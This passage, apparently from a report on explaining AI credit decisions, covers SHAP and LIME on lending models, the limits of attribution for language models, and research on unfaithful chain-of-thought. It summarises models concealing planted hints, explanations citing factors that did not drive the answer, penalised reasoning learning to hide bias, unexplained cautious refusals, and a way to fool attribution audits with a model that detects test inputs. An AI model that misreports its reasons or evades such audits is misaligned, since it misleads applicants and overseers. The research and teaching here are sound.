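| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Complex models, four random inputs | 33% | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | 16% |
| Logistic regression, four random inputs | 27% | 2% |

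The SHAP rows cover only tools that picked the inputs with the largest adverse values. Two other tools ranked SHAP values by size and ignored the sign, and they did worse on complex models. On Ana's scorecard, ignoring the sign would make income stability, which helped her, rank equally with length of history.

SHAP clearly outperformed LIME on complex models, where LIME did little better than choosing inputs at random. This is probably the study's most useful result for lenders. It is weaker evidence that the reasons were accurate in an absolute sense, because a tool can pass the first test by naming inputs that are merely correlated with the real cause. Even with the best tools, improving the four named inputs left most applicants refused, because four inputs seldom determine the decision in a model with hundreds.

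The tools' results also differed. When two SHAP tools each picked four inputs, an average of 2.4 matched for the logistic regression and 1.3 for the complex models. More matched when the researchers counted related inputs as the same, so reason codes would hide some of the differences. The researchers could not test reason codes directly because the data supplier had masked many of the inputs' names.

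FinRegLab's follow-up, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), concluded that some tools give reliable information about a model but that none is best for every regulatory task. It also reported that lenders, advocates and researchers were still debating whether such information is enough.

### The industry's defence

Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) makes the strongest claims for the method. Zest AI, which sells lending models and took part in FinRegLab's study, calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way to explain how ML models make decisions". It rejects drop one because it cannot handle interactions, and LIME because it explains a simplified copy of the model. The CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular warned about explanations that only approximate a model. Zest AI argues that its own methods differ because it computes Shapley values from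 the model itself and uses integrated gradients for neural networks.

TreeSHAP's arithmetic is exact, and it explains the original model rather than a simpler replacement. The lender still has to choose a baseline and decide how to group the inputs, and those choices can change the reasons.

Zest AI also denies that simpler models would solve the problem. It argues that even a traditional model may have dozens of inputs, and that lenders use software to compute its reason codes after the decision in much the same way. It adds that simpler models are less accurate, so lenders refuse people who would have repaid. In its experience, switching to machine learning has often raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% without increasing risk, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to check the figure.

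Zest AI's own test of accuracy uses reason codes. Marie, an invented applicant, has a 58% predicted risk of default, and her main reason is "recent delinquencies". Zest AI replaces her three delinquency inputs with values from approved borrowers and scores her again. Her risk falls to 27%, and "recent delinquencies" drops out of her list of reasons. On a real model, such replacements improved applicants' scores by between 15% and 53% on average, depending on the reason, and each reason fell at least five places in the ranking.

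This shows that the stated reasons had some effect on the score, but not that they were the principal reasons. Giving applicants better values for a reason Zest AI had not listed might have improved their scores just as much, and the company reports no such comparison. The fall in ranking is even weaker evidence, because the same attribution method produces the ranking.

Zest AI also overstates FinRegLab's findings when it writes that no other approach performed better on simple or complex models. On the logistic regression, changing the inputs LIME identified got 16% of applicants approved, compared with 9% for SHAP.

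### Gaming, disagreement and impossibility

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest company could fool both LIME and SHAP, an objection to attribution that predates FinRegLab's study and still shapes the debate. Both methods work by running made-up records through a model, and these records often look different from real ones. The researchers trained a detector to tell them apart, then built a model that discriminated by race or sex on real records but followed a harmless rule on made-up ones. The explanations pointed to the harmless rule. An examiner who suspects a lender of hiding discrimination therefore cannot rely on attributions alone and has to test the model on realistic applications.

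In 2022 Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several models and datasets. They found that the methods often ranked inputs differently for the same prediction, which they named the "disagreement problem." Data scientists told them they mostly settled such conflicts by personal rules of thumb. A lender could abuse this by running several methods and sending whichever list of reasons looks least embarrassing.

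Bilodeau and colleagues went further in a paper that first appeared the same year. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the whole difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. They proved that if a model is flexible enough, these methods can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

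Suppose Ana and the baseline applicant differ only in card utilisation, 82% against 40%, and Ana scores 15 points lower. The attribution for card utilisation is then −15, however the model behaves between those two values. If Ana paid her balances down to 75%, a flexible model might raise her score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The theorems therefore undermine advice about the future more than they undermine a statement of how two applicants' scores differ. A lender can avoid part of the problem by building a model in which higher card utilisation never improves the score. Nair and colleagues used a neural network with such restrictions in their case study.

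Research in 2026 has mostly extended these doubts. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) draws on many constructed cases in which SHAP scores mislead about which inputs matter. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports a benchmark on tabular data in which no attribution method was best throughout, and cautions against choosing one by reputation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models of different types can make identical predictions but give different attributions. This last finding matters less for an adverse action notice, because the notice has to describe the model the lender used, even though another model may well have reached the same answer differently.

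A more constructive proposal is to attach to each explanation a plain statement of what a reader may conclude from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) develops a card of this kind for SHAP, using a medical diagnosis as the example, but the card can connect the SHAP values to the prediction only if the model has no strong interactions between features. The model that took 40 points from Ana for the combination of two faults would not meet that condition.

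### Whether the decision was wrong

An attribution can be accurate and still not help Ana show that the lender made a mistake. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. The applicant might cite this apparent error in a complaint, but *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that it only reveals an error somewhere among similar cases. The model may still have judged this applicant correctly.

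The argument covers LIME, counterfactual explanations and Anchors, a method that looks for a rule sufficient to produce the result. It does not cover Shapley values, but the same gap seems to exist there. A value of −20 for payment history shows how much Ana's record counted against her, but it would be the same whether she missed the payment or someone with the same name did.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

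- a false entry in the applicant's data that changed the outcome
- other, equally good models that would have approved the applicant
- relevant facts about the applicant that the lender ignored and that would overturn the decision

Attribution does not directly provide any of these, but Ana can use it to decide which entry to check first. The researchers argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence. In the United States, Ana would have to start with her credit report.

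### What makes an explanation faithful

Zest AI's test and FinRegLab's two tests all measure faithfulness, but each measures something different. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how far such measures can diverge. Three of the criteria they examine are:

- Infidelity: the tester changes some inputs and compares the change in output that the attribution predicts with the actual change. The measure is the average squared error, so lower is better.
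- Sufficiency: the tester keeps only the inputs that the explanation names. The less the support for the decision falls, the better.
- Comprehensiveness: the tester removes the named inputs. The more the support falls, the better.

The researchers build a model with four inputs, here called A to D, whose support for a decision is 20. Removing A alone lowers the support by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. They then compare three explanations that put different pairs of inputs first.

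| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The explanation with A and B at the top perfectly predicts the effect of changing any one feature. But when the tester keeps only A and B, the support drops to 1, so these two are not enough to sustain the decision. C and D each have little effect alone, but removing both also lowers the support to 1.

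The pattern may help explain FinRegLab's mixed results for the logistic regression. SHAP did better on the test that matched applicants on the named inputs and let the rest vary, which resembles sufficiency. LIME did better on the test that changed the named inputs, which resembles comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" has no complete meaning until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to mean. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depended on these factors, or that they were enough to produce it. The choice between these meanings has to depend on how the explanation will be used.

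They apply this to the Wells Fargo procedure, which ranks groups of inputs by B-Shap (Baseline Shapley), the version of the Shapley value that uses one approved profile as the baseline. They find that the notice rules give guidance on which baseline to choose. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, one of Regulation B's examples uses applicants at or just above the pass mark, and Congress wanted people to learn where they fell short. These points all support using a profile close to the standard for approval, whereas the illustration by Nair and colleagues uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

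The argument is persuasive as a matter of good practice, but the law does not require lenders to follow it. The commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants, so a lender that uses the overall average is not in breach.

The rules give much less guidance on interactions between features. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high card utilisation, which together add 4 to a measure of risk but add nothing separately. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap divides the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the card utilisation would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the notice. If the credit bureau had recorded the card balance incorrectly, the notice would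 not prompt the applicant to check it.

The drop-one method, which Zest AI rejects, would put those two factors first. It fails in the opposite case, where a model imposes a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, removing one changes nothing, so the method gives neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open because the regulation requires the principal reasons but does not define how to rank factors that act together. The lender in their example could avoid the problem by listing all four factors, which the commentary allows. With 652 inputs, there will often be more interacting factors than a notice can usefully list.

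## What happens when feature attribution is applied to a language model

The credit models that FinRegLab tested took a fixed set of inputs and returned a probability of default. Feature attribution assumes a fixed list of named inputs, any of which a tester can remove or replace and still have a sensible record. It also assumes that the output is one number, that the same record always gives the same number, and that nothing outside the list affects that number. Ana's scorecards meet all these conditions, but each becomes doubtful when a language model decides from her credit file, three months of bank statements and a letter.

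### Dividing and deleting text

The tester first has to decide what counts as an input. Suppose Ana's letter contains the sentence "I had no job for seven months after my son was born." The tester can score it as one input or as twelve words. Scores for words are hard to turn into reasons, since the lender can't write in a notice that "after" counted against her. A score for the whole sentence is easier to read, but it doesn't separate the employment gap from the birth, and the lender may lawfully hold only the gap against her.

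Attribution also cannot score something that Ana left out. If the model declined because she never mentioned any savings, the tester has no passage to remove. Upstart can tell applicants that information was missing because its model has a field for each figure, which may be empty, whereas a letter has no such fields.

Removing text causes its own problems. A tester can replace Ana's card utilisation with the average applicant's, but there is no average letter to substitute for hers. *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025), lists the choice of how to remove inputs as one of the main challenges in using SHAP. Suppose the sentence about the gap is followed by "That ended five months ago, when I started my current job." If the tester deletes the sentence about the gap, "that" refers to whatever came before it, and the output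 may change because the letter no longer makes sense.

Feature attribution can miss an influence when the same information appears more than once. Ana's credit file shows high card balances, and her bank statements show large payments to the card company. If the tester deletes only one of these, the other still indicates the debt, and the output may barely change. A method that deletes one passage at a time would then score both passages near zero, even if card debt was the main reason for the refusal.

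### Turning "decline" into a number

Feature attribution requires a numerical output, but the lender's model returns a word. The tester can use the probability of "decline", because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that these probabilities are easy to get from a model that runs locally, as opposed to one behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface. A lender that rents its model may not have access to them.

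The probability of the last word is much less useful if the model writes a chain of thought first. After two paragraphs arguing that Ana is a poor risk, "decline" is almost certain, whatever her letter says. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with a simpler answer: "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so attribution may find no source for it, even though the source document gives the year of birth.

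The tester can avoid this by letting the model write new reasoning for each altered file and counting how often it declines. But the counts are noisy. Suppose the model declines in 14 of 20 runs with the sentence about the gap and in 11 of 20 without it. The difference is 15 percentage points and its standard error is also about 15 points, so the tester can't tell whether the sentence mattered.

Randomness can also break the Shapley value's rule that an input with no effect gets a value of zero. If the model picks its words partly at random, its answers with and without that input can differ by chance. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that storing the model's answer for each combination of inputs and reusing it restores this property. But the stored answers are still a random draw, so a second set could give Ana different reasons. Turning off random selection helps, but Shilpika and colleagues found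 that rounding on graphics processors can slightly change the probabilities even when the prompt and the generated text stay the same.

### Influences outside Ana's file

In training, a language model learns associations that appear nowhere in Ana's documents. It might, for example, link a career break after a birth with leaving work again. Attribution would then give her sentence a high score without revealing the association behind it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a passage that supports the answer may also get a low score, because the model had already learned the same fact in training.

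If the lender's prompt includes the rule "decline anyone with less than six months in their current job", the refusal depends on both the rule and Ana's "five months". ContextCite, developed by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, scores the documents and leaves the query unchanged, so a rule in the query would get no score. If the tester treats the rule as an input and nothing else in the file would lead to a refusal, the Shapley value gives the rule and "five months" equal scores. Ana would learn more from reading the rule, even though only the "five months" is a fact about her.

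Even the format of the data can affect the result. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. It presented the same records in several formats, from a list of labelled values to sentences such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The format significantly affected both the accuracy and the fairness of the predictions. It could therefore determine whether a loan is approved, but it would never appear in a list of factors about the applicant.

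When a model uses retrieval or tools, the tester must also choose whether to rerun them after each deletion. The two options can give different explanations of the same refusal, neither of them obviously wrong. Suppose the model searches the web for Ana's employer and finds an article about layoffs. If the tester keeps the article in the prompt while deleting parts of her file, the test attributes most of the refusal to the article. If the model searches again each time, deleting the employer's name also removes the article, so the test attributes the refusal to the name.

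### Methods that score tokens and passages

Several methods try to address these problems, and they need different kinds of access to the model. *TokenSHAP* (2024) adapts the Shapley value to prompts. It treats each token or piece of text as a player and estimates its Shapley value by running the model on a random sample of the possible combinations. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends this kind of approach for financial text. It proves that Shapley values computed from a single baseline satisfy a set of conditions drawn from financial knowledge, and concludes that they are reliable for language models. The proofs concern how the method divides an output among given inputs, so they don't help a lender decide whether Ana's sentence is one input or two.

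Gradient methods need the model's weights. One such method, integrated gradients, can score each number in the list that represents a token inside the model. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) then adds up these scores to get one score per token.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also uses the model's internals. It passes the output's score back through the layers, dividing it at each one, until every input token has a share. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) lists AttnLRP, a version for transformers, among the most advanced methods designed for language models. A lender that rents its model can use neither this method nor integrated gradients unless the supplier runs them.

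ContextCite needs only the probability of the original answer. It works in four steps:

- Divide the documents into passages, usually sentences.
- Delete a random selection of them, with each passage having a 50% chance of staying in, and repeat this at least 32 times.
- Record the probability of the original answer each time and convert it to log-odds, a scale without upper or lower limits.
- Fit a simple formula that predicts the log-odds from the passages present, using a technique that sets most weights to zero.

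The weights are the scores. If deleting the sentence about the gap reduces the probability of "decline" from 80% to 50%, its weight should be about ln 4, or 1.4.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 deletions, it consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives. One alternative, which scored each sentence by the attention the model gave it, came close on one model but did poorly on the other. Scoring single words instead of sentences was less accurate and may need more deletions, perhaps because an answer depends on more words than sentences and the words depend on each other.

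The most recent method here is the probabilistic score that Shilpika and colleagues proposed in 2026. It takes a prompt and a fixed response, and scores each token in the prompt:

A = log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ]

The lower probability is an average over every token in the model's vocabulary that could appear in the same position, weighted by each token's probability under the model given the text before and after. A language model predicts each token only from the text before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to calculate these weights.

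Suppose the probability of "decline" is 80% with "seven months", and averages 50% over the numbers that might replace "seven". The score for "seven" is then log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. The likely replacements for "son", such as "daughter" and "baby", would probably leave the output unchanged. "Son" would therefore score close to zero even if the model had declined Ana because of the birth, since the rest of the sentence still reveals the birth.

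The researchers compared their score with five other methods, including LIME, on four measures of faithfulness. Their score usually did better than the others or nearly as well. But they tested it on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and on seven short prompts, such as a question about the launch of a space probe. The results are therefore little evidence of how the method would perform on a loan file.

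### The cost, and how grouping changes the reasons

Suppose Ana's documents contain 40 sentences. Calculating exact Shapley values would require running the model on every combination of sentences, about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) in all. At one second per run, this would take about 35,000 years. If the tester groups the sentences into ten sections, there are only 1,024 combinations, which would take about 17 minutes.

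| Method | Inputs | What it needs from the model | Approximate evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 40 sentences | A numerical output | 1.1 trillion |
| Exact Shapley values | 10 sections | A numerical output | 1,024 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 21 loan fields | A numerical output | 440 |
| Random deletion, as in ContextCite | 98 sentences | Probability of the answer | 32 |
| Probabilistic score | 300 tokens | Probability of every token | 30 million |

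The figure of 440 comes from *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), which used four random orders of the 21 fields and five reference records, so each applicant took 4 × 22 × 5 calls. With only four orders, a second sample might well reverse the ranking of two close factors. The last row assumes that the tester tries each of 100,000 vocabulary tokens in all 300 positions. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most likely tokens to save time.

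ContextCite needs so few runs because it assumes that only a handful of passages matter and that their effects add up. The second assumption fails if the gap counts against Ana only when combined with the birth. Earlier methods for finding such interactions could handle about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (2025) increases this to about 1,000, but it takes tens of thousands of runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) trains decision trees to imitate the language model's answers and looks for interactions in the trees. This reduces the number of runs tenfold, but a single refusal still takes thousands.

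Grouping makes exact values feasible to compute, but it can also change the reasons, even when the model and the file stay the same. Suppose the sentence about the employment gap adds 20 percentage points to the probability of "decline", the sentence about returning to work subtracts 15, the card balances add 10, and these effects add up. If the tester scores each sentence separately, the employment gap is the leading reason. If the tester scores the letter as one section, the letter adds 20 − 15 = 5 points, and the card balances become the leading reason.

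Dividing the file by document also produces results such as "your letter", which Ana could not act on. Groups that a notice could name, such as employment, debts and payment history, make more sense, but somebody has to assign every sentence to a group. If the birth goes under "employment", the attribution will hide its effect on the decision, which an examiner would want to find.

### Experiments on loan applications

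Most tests of attribution on language models have used short lists of loan data, which suit the method much better than letters do. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues used records from LendingClub, a US lending platform, with 21 fields per loan. They told three small open models to write the probability of repayment and gave them no examples to learn from. They computed SHAP values for 250 loans and compared them with those of LightGBM, a conventional model built from decision trees and trained on the same kind of loans.

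The models shared several of their most important factors, such as income and LendingClub's own risk grade, but the weights differed considerably. Loan length ranked third for LightGBM and had almost no effect on two of the three language models. A higher interest rate lowered the predicted chance of repayment in all three but raised it in LightGBM. The language models' direction is more intuitive. LightGBM also had the loan's grade as an input, which already reflects much of the risk, so the remaining effect of the interest rate may have been misleading.

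A follow-up by the same group, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), found even less agreement. It compared four language models with LightGBM on loan repayment, company bankruptcy and the expiry of financial licences, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average for loan repayment was only 0.15, and the models agreed on the direction of a factor's effect about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports an average tau of 0.78 among five models within one credit-scoring system, but it used different data, so the comparison is only rough.

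The attributions could still be correct despite this disagreement, since a language model and LightGBM may use the same data differently. To test the attributions, the researchers would have had to change the named factors and check whether the result changed, as FinRegLab did. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues do recommend varying the order and wording of the fields to see whether the explanation stays the same.

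In their attribution experiments, Azime and colleagues replaced parts of each loan application with values from other applications and measured the effect on the answer. In the US data, the loan's identification number, such as "LP002101", influenced most decisions. In the Ghanaian data, they found no factor that the models consistently relied on.

A US lender with such a model would have to cite the application number in its notice, so it should remove the number from the prompt or stop using the model. Attribution was useful here because it exposed a fault, but it gave applicants nothing they could act on.

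All of these language models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. LightGBM predicted LendingClub repayments better than all three language models tested on that data, and with the default format, none of the ten language models that Azime and colleagues tested beat a simple logistic regression. A current model might well ignore an identification number, but it is also more likely to write long reasoning and use tools, which makes attribution harder.

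### Transformers trained on transactions

Some financial companies train transformers on account records instead of ordinary text. *CADENCE* (2026) describes several of these models. PRAGMA was trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million customers, and its developers adapted it to credit scoring and fraud detection. Visa's TREASURE was trained on six billion card transactions to predict a cardholder's next one. Affirm's transformer for loan decisions may be similar.

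These models suit attribution better than a language model does. Each transaction has the same fields, such as date, amount and merchant, and a tester can delete a whole transaction without leaving a broken sentence. A model adapted to credit scoring can also return a probability directly. The method that scores each event in a medical record would work in much the same way on Ana's bank statements.

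There is some evidence that attribution scores are reasonably stable. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) trained several types of fraud model three times each and compared how each type ranked its inputs across the three runs. Agreement was 0.86 for the transformer and 0.91 for a model built from decision trees, where 1 means identical rankings. Deleting the ten inputs with the highest scores also affected predictions far more than deleting ten at random. However, these models used columns of transaction data rather than text such as a customer's letter.

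Turning the scores into reasons is still difficult. *FinTRec* (2025), which covers transformers for targeting financial products at customers, found that a model could predict almost as well from a few events as from the whole history. If the highest score in Ana's statements went to a payment of 43 dollars on 3 March, the lender would have to find out whether the amount, the merchant or the timing mattered, and then group similar payments under a heading such as "irregular spending". If the model reacted to a salary payment that never arrived, the lender would again have nothing to delete.

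*TRACK* (2026) describes a system for detecting money laundering, designed to combine an account's transactions so that the exact contribution of each to the final score is known. According to the paper, however, these contributions describe the computation and are not a rationale that an investigator has validated.

### Decisions that attribution can still explain

Attribution works best when a lender uses a language model much like a scorecard. Suppose the prompt contains ten labelled fields and no free text, the model answers with one word and no reasoning, and the lender has the probability of each answer and keeps the same version of the model. The lender can then compute exact Shapley values for Ana in 1,024 runs per baseline. Choosing a baseline and handling interactions are as difficult as with any complex credit model, but using a language model adds no new difficulties in principle.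 However, a lender with ten labelled fields has little reason to use a language model, and a conventional model may well predict better.

Attribution is still somewhat useful after Ana's letter is added, but it is less informative. If the model still answers immediately, ContextCite could show that the sentence about the seven months affected the output more than any other. A US lender could then give "gap in employment" as a reason. That reason would be accurate only if the gap rather than the birth caused the output, which a score for the whole sentence cannot establish.

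Attribution no longer gives Ana a usable reason if the model searches for more information and writes several pages of reasoning before declining her application. The lender could still calculate a score for every passage, but the scores would depend on whether the lender kept the search results and the reasoning fixed. Even if her employer's name scored high, Ana would not know whether to correct an error, wait a few months or complain of discrimination.

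## Whether a model's own account of its reasons can be relied on

If attribution gives the lender no usable reason for refusing Ana, it can simply ask the model for one. There are three kinds of text that a US lender might copy into her notice:

- The chain of thought. Ana's might include "Five months in the current job is too short to show a stable income."
- A reason that the lender requests after the decision, for example by asking "Why did you decline this application?"
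- A stated weight for each factor, such as 50% for the employment gap, 30% for card balances and 20% for the missed payment.

The chain of thought comes before the decision and may have helped produce it, but a reason requested afterwards cannot have. The model writes that reason from the file, the word "decline" and the lender's question. It may draw on the same internal computations that led to the refusal, but there is no guarantee that it does. If the model gives its reasons percentage weights, it generates "50%" like any other text, without measuring anything, even though the weights look like feature attributions.

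A lender that rents its model from a developer may not see the full chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points out that developers have reason to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on it. The lender might then receive only a summary, which could omit a reason for the decision.

### Why training does not make an explanation faithful

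Developers first train a language model to predict text, including many explanations that people have written. The model learns from these which reasons usually accompany a refused loan. Developers then train it to give answers that people rate highly. The raters can judge whether an explanation is clear and convincing, but they can't see the computation behind it. Developers also train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, on problems with known solutions, and reward them mainly for the final answer. None of this training compares the explanation with what actually drove the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that self-explanations convince people, but that it is unclear whether they accurately describe the model's behaviour.

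A model's written reasoning can still be faithful as a by-product of solving a hard problem. If the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps, those steps probably affect its answer. But a model can decline a loan application as soon as it has read the file, so any reasoning it writes before giving its decision may only justify an answer it had already reached.

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and each needs its own test.

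| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The text justifies an answer that the model had already settled on | Add something that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or cut the text, and check whether the answer changes as expected |
| The exact wording carries information that readers can't see | Paraphrase the text, and check whether the model does worse |

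A lender might try to fix the problem with more training, for example by penalising any reasoning that mentions the birth of a child. The model could then learn to leave births out of its text while still marking applicants down for them. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising the content of a chain of thought can have this effect. Ana would then be worse off, because the text would no longer contain the one clue to what had happened.

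### Planted hints

Much of this research started with Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the models' answers shifted significantly towards the suggested one, but their explanations did not mention the added text. In another experiment, the researchers asked ambiguous questions about two people and included weak evidence that could favour either. The models sometimes chose according to a stereotype and cited the weak evidence as their reason.

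In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought usually didn't mention the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looks separately at the chain of thought and the answer the user sees. It covers 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer.

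| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In both the chain of thought and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer mentioned it in only 33%. A lender that took its reasons from the answer would have missed the hint about two times in three. The rates varied widely between models and between types of hint. The chain-of-thought rates are much higher than those in the 2025 results, but the models and hints were different, so this doesn't prove that models have improved.

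A loan file may contain hints about the decision, though probably none as direct as "the answer is decline". Suppose a broker's note in Ana's file calls her application "weak". The model might decline the loan because of the note, then write three paragraphs attributing the decision to her card balances.

Some researchers think these experiments set the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable for explanations in general, since an incomplete account can still be true. But it doesn't help a US lender much, because under Regulation B's commentary the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the broker's note was one of the principal reasons for refusing Ana, a notice that cites only her card balances is inaccurate, even if the balances also counted.

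### Whether explanations name what moved the answer

A hint experiment tests for one planted influence. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead compared all the facts that mattered to an answer with all the facts the explanation cited. The researchers had a second language model identify the concepts in a question, such as two people's wealth or what they were doing, and rewrite the question with one concept removed or swapped. They collected 50 responses to each version. They measured a concept's real effect by how much the answers shifted, and counted how often the explanations gave that concept as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures. It is 1 if the models cite concepts in proportion to their effects and 0 if the two are unrelated.

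One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. (GPT-3.5 likewise never mentioned sex when it compared two candidates for a nursing job.)

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
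|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score rests on only 30 questions, and GPT-4o's true score on the social bias questions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86, so the table can't show which model is the most faithful. The individual failures are more informative. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the vital signs, which had little effect. This case is probably a better parallel to lending than the bake sale, because both facts were legitimate grounds for a medical decision and the explanations still cited the wrong one.

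The researchers also found a failure that earlier work had not reported. The GPT models often refused to choose between the two men, giving the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the details about the men's wealth, which left the question just as ambiguous, both models frequently picked one of them. The researchers suspect that safety training makes models cautious when a question mentions social identity, and that the explanations omit this caution. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not make the explanations more faithful, and sometimes made them less so. A lender therefore cannot assume that an instruction such as "ignore family circumstances" will make the stated reasons accurate.

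### Newer models

Hint experiments become less useful as models improve, because a better model is less likely to follow a misleading hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this problem by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Most of the cases came from tables of real records, and the two records in a pair differed in at most two facts.

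Five other models saw a tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks, which is good evidence against dismissing self-explanations altogether.

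But even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the predictors' mistakes, and some made the predictions worse. Explanations from frontier models led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 7% of cases, compared with 15% for the smallest model tested. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men.

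In an income-prediction task, models' explanations were misleading more often when education or occupation changed than when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that this was mostly because the models described their use of relevant facts poorly, not because they concealed social bias. This is less worrying for discrimination law than for the duty to state principal reasons, because those reasons are usually relevant facts such as education or occupation.

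These models are now about a year old. For the latest ones, most of the evidence comes from the developers' own tests, which Davies and Bearman reviewed up to mid-October 2026. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks without a chain of thought, and has much more control over what it writes when it uses one. Anthropic's audits consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind did not systematically report on faithfulness. None of the three companies published a full set of tests covering all three failures in the first table.

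Newer models therefore do not reliably give more faithful accounts of their reasons. The change in GPT-6 Astra matters most for Ana's lender, because there is less reason to assume that a model's text describes how it decided when the model needs to write less to decide.

### Training a model to report its own weights

The work described so far tested explanations that models give without special training. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked whether training could improve these explanations. Nobody normally knows how much weight a model actually gives each factor in a decision, so the researchers created known weights to check the explanations against.

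Researchers invented 100 characters, each choosing between two options of the same kind, such as two flats or two refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes. Each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute and preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then used another 50 choices per character to estimate the weights the models had learned, and in separate conversations asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

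| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
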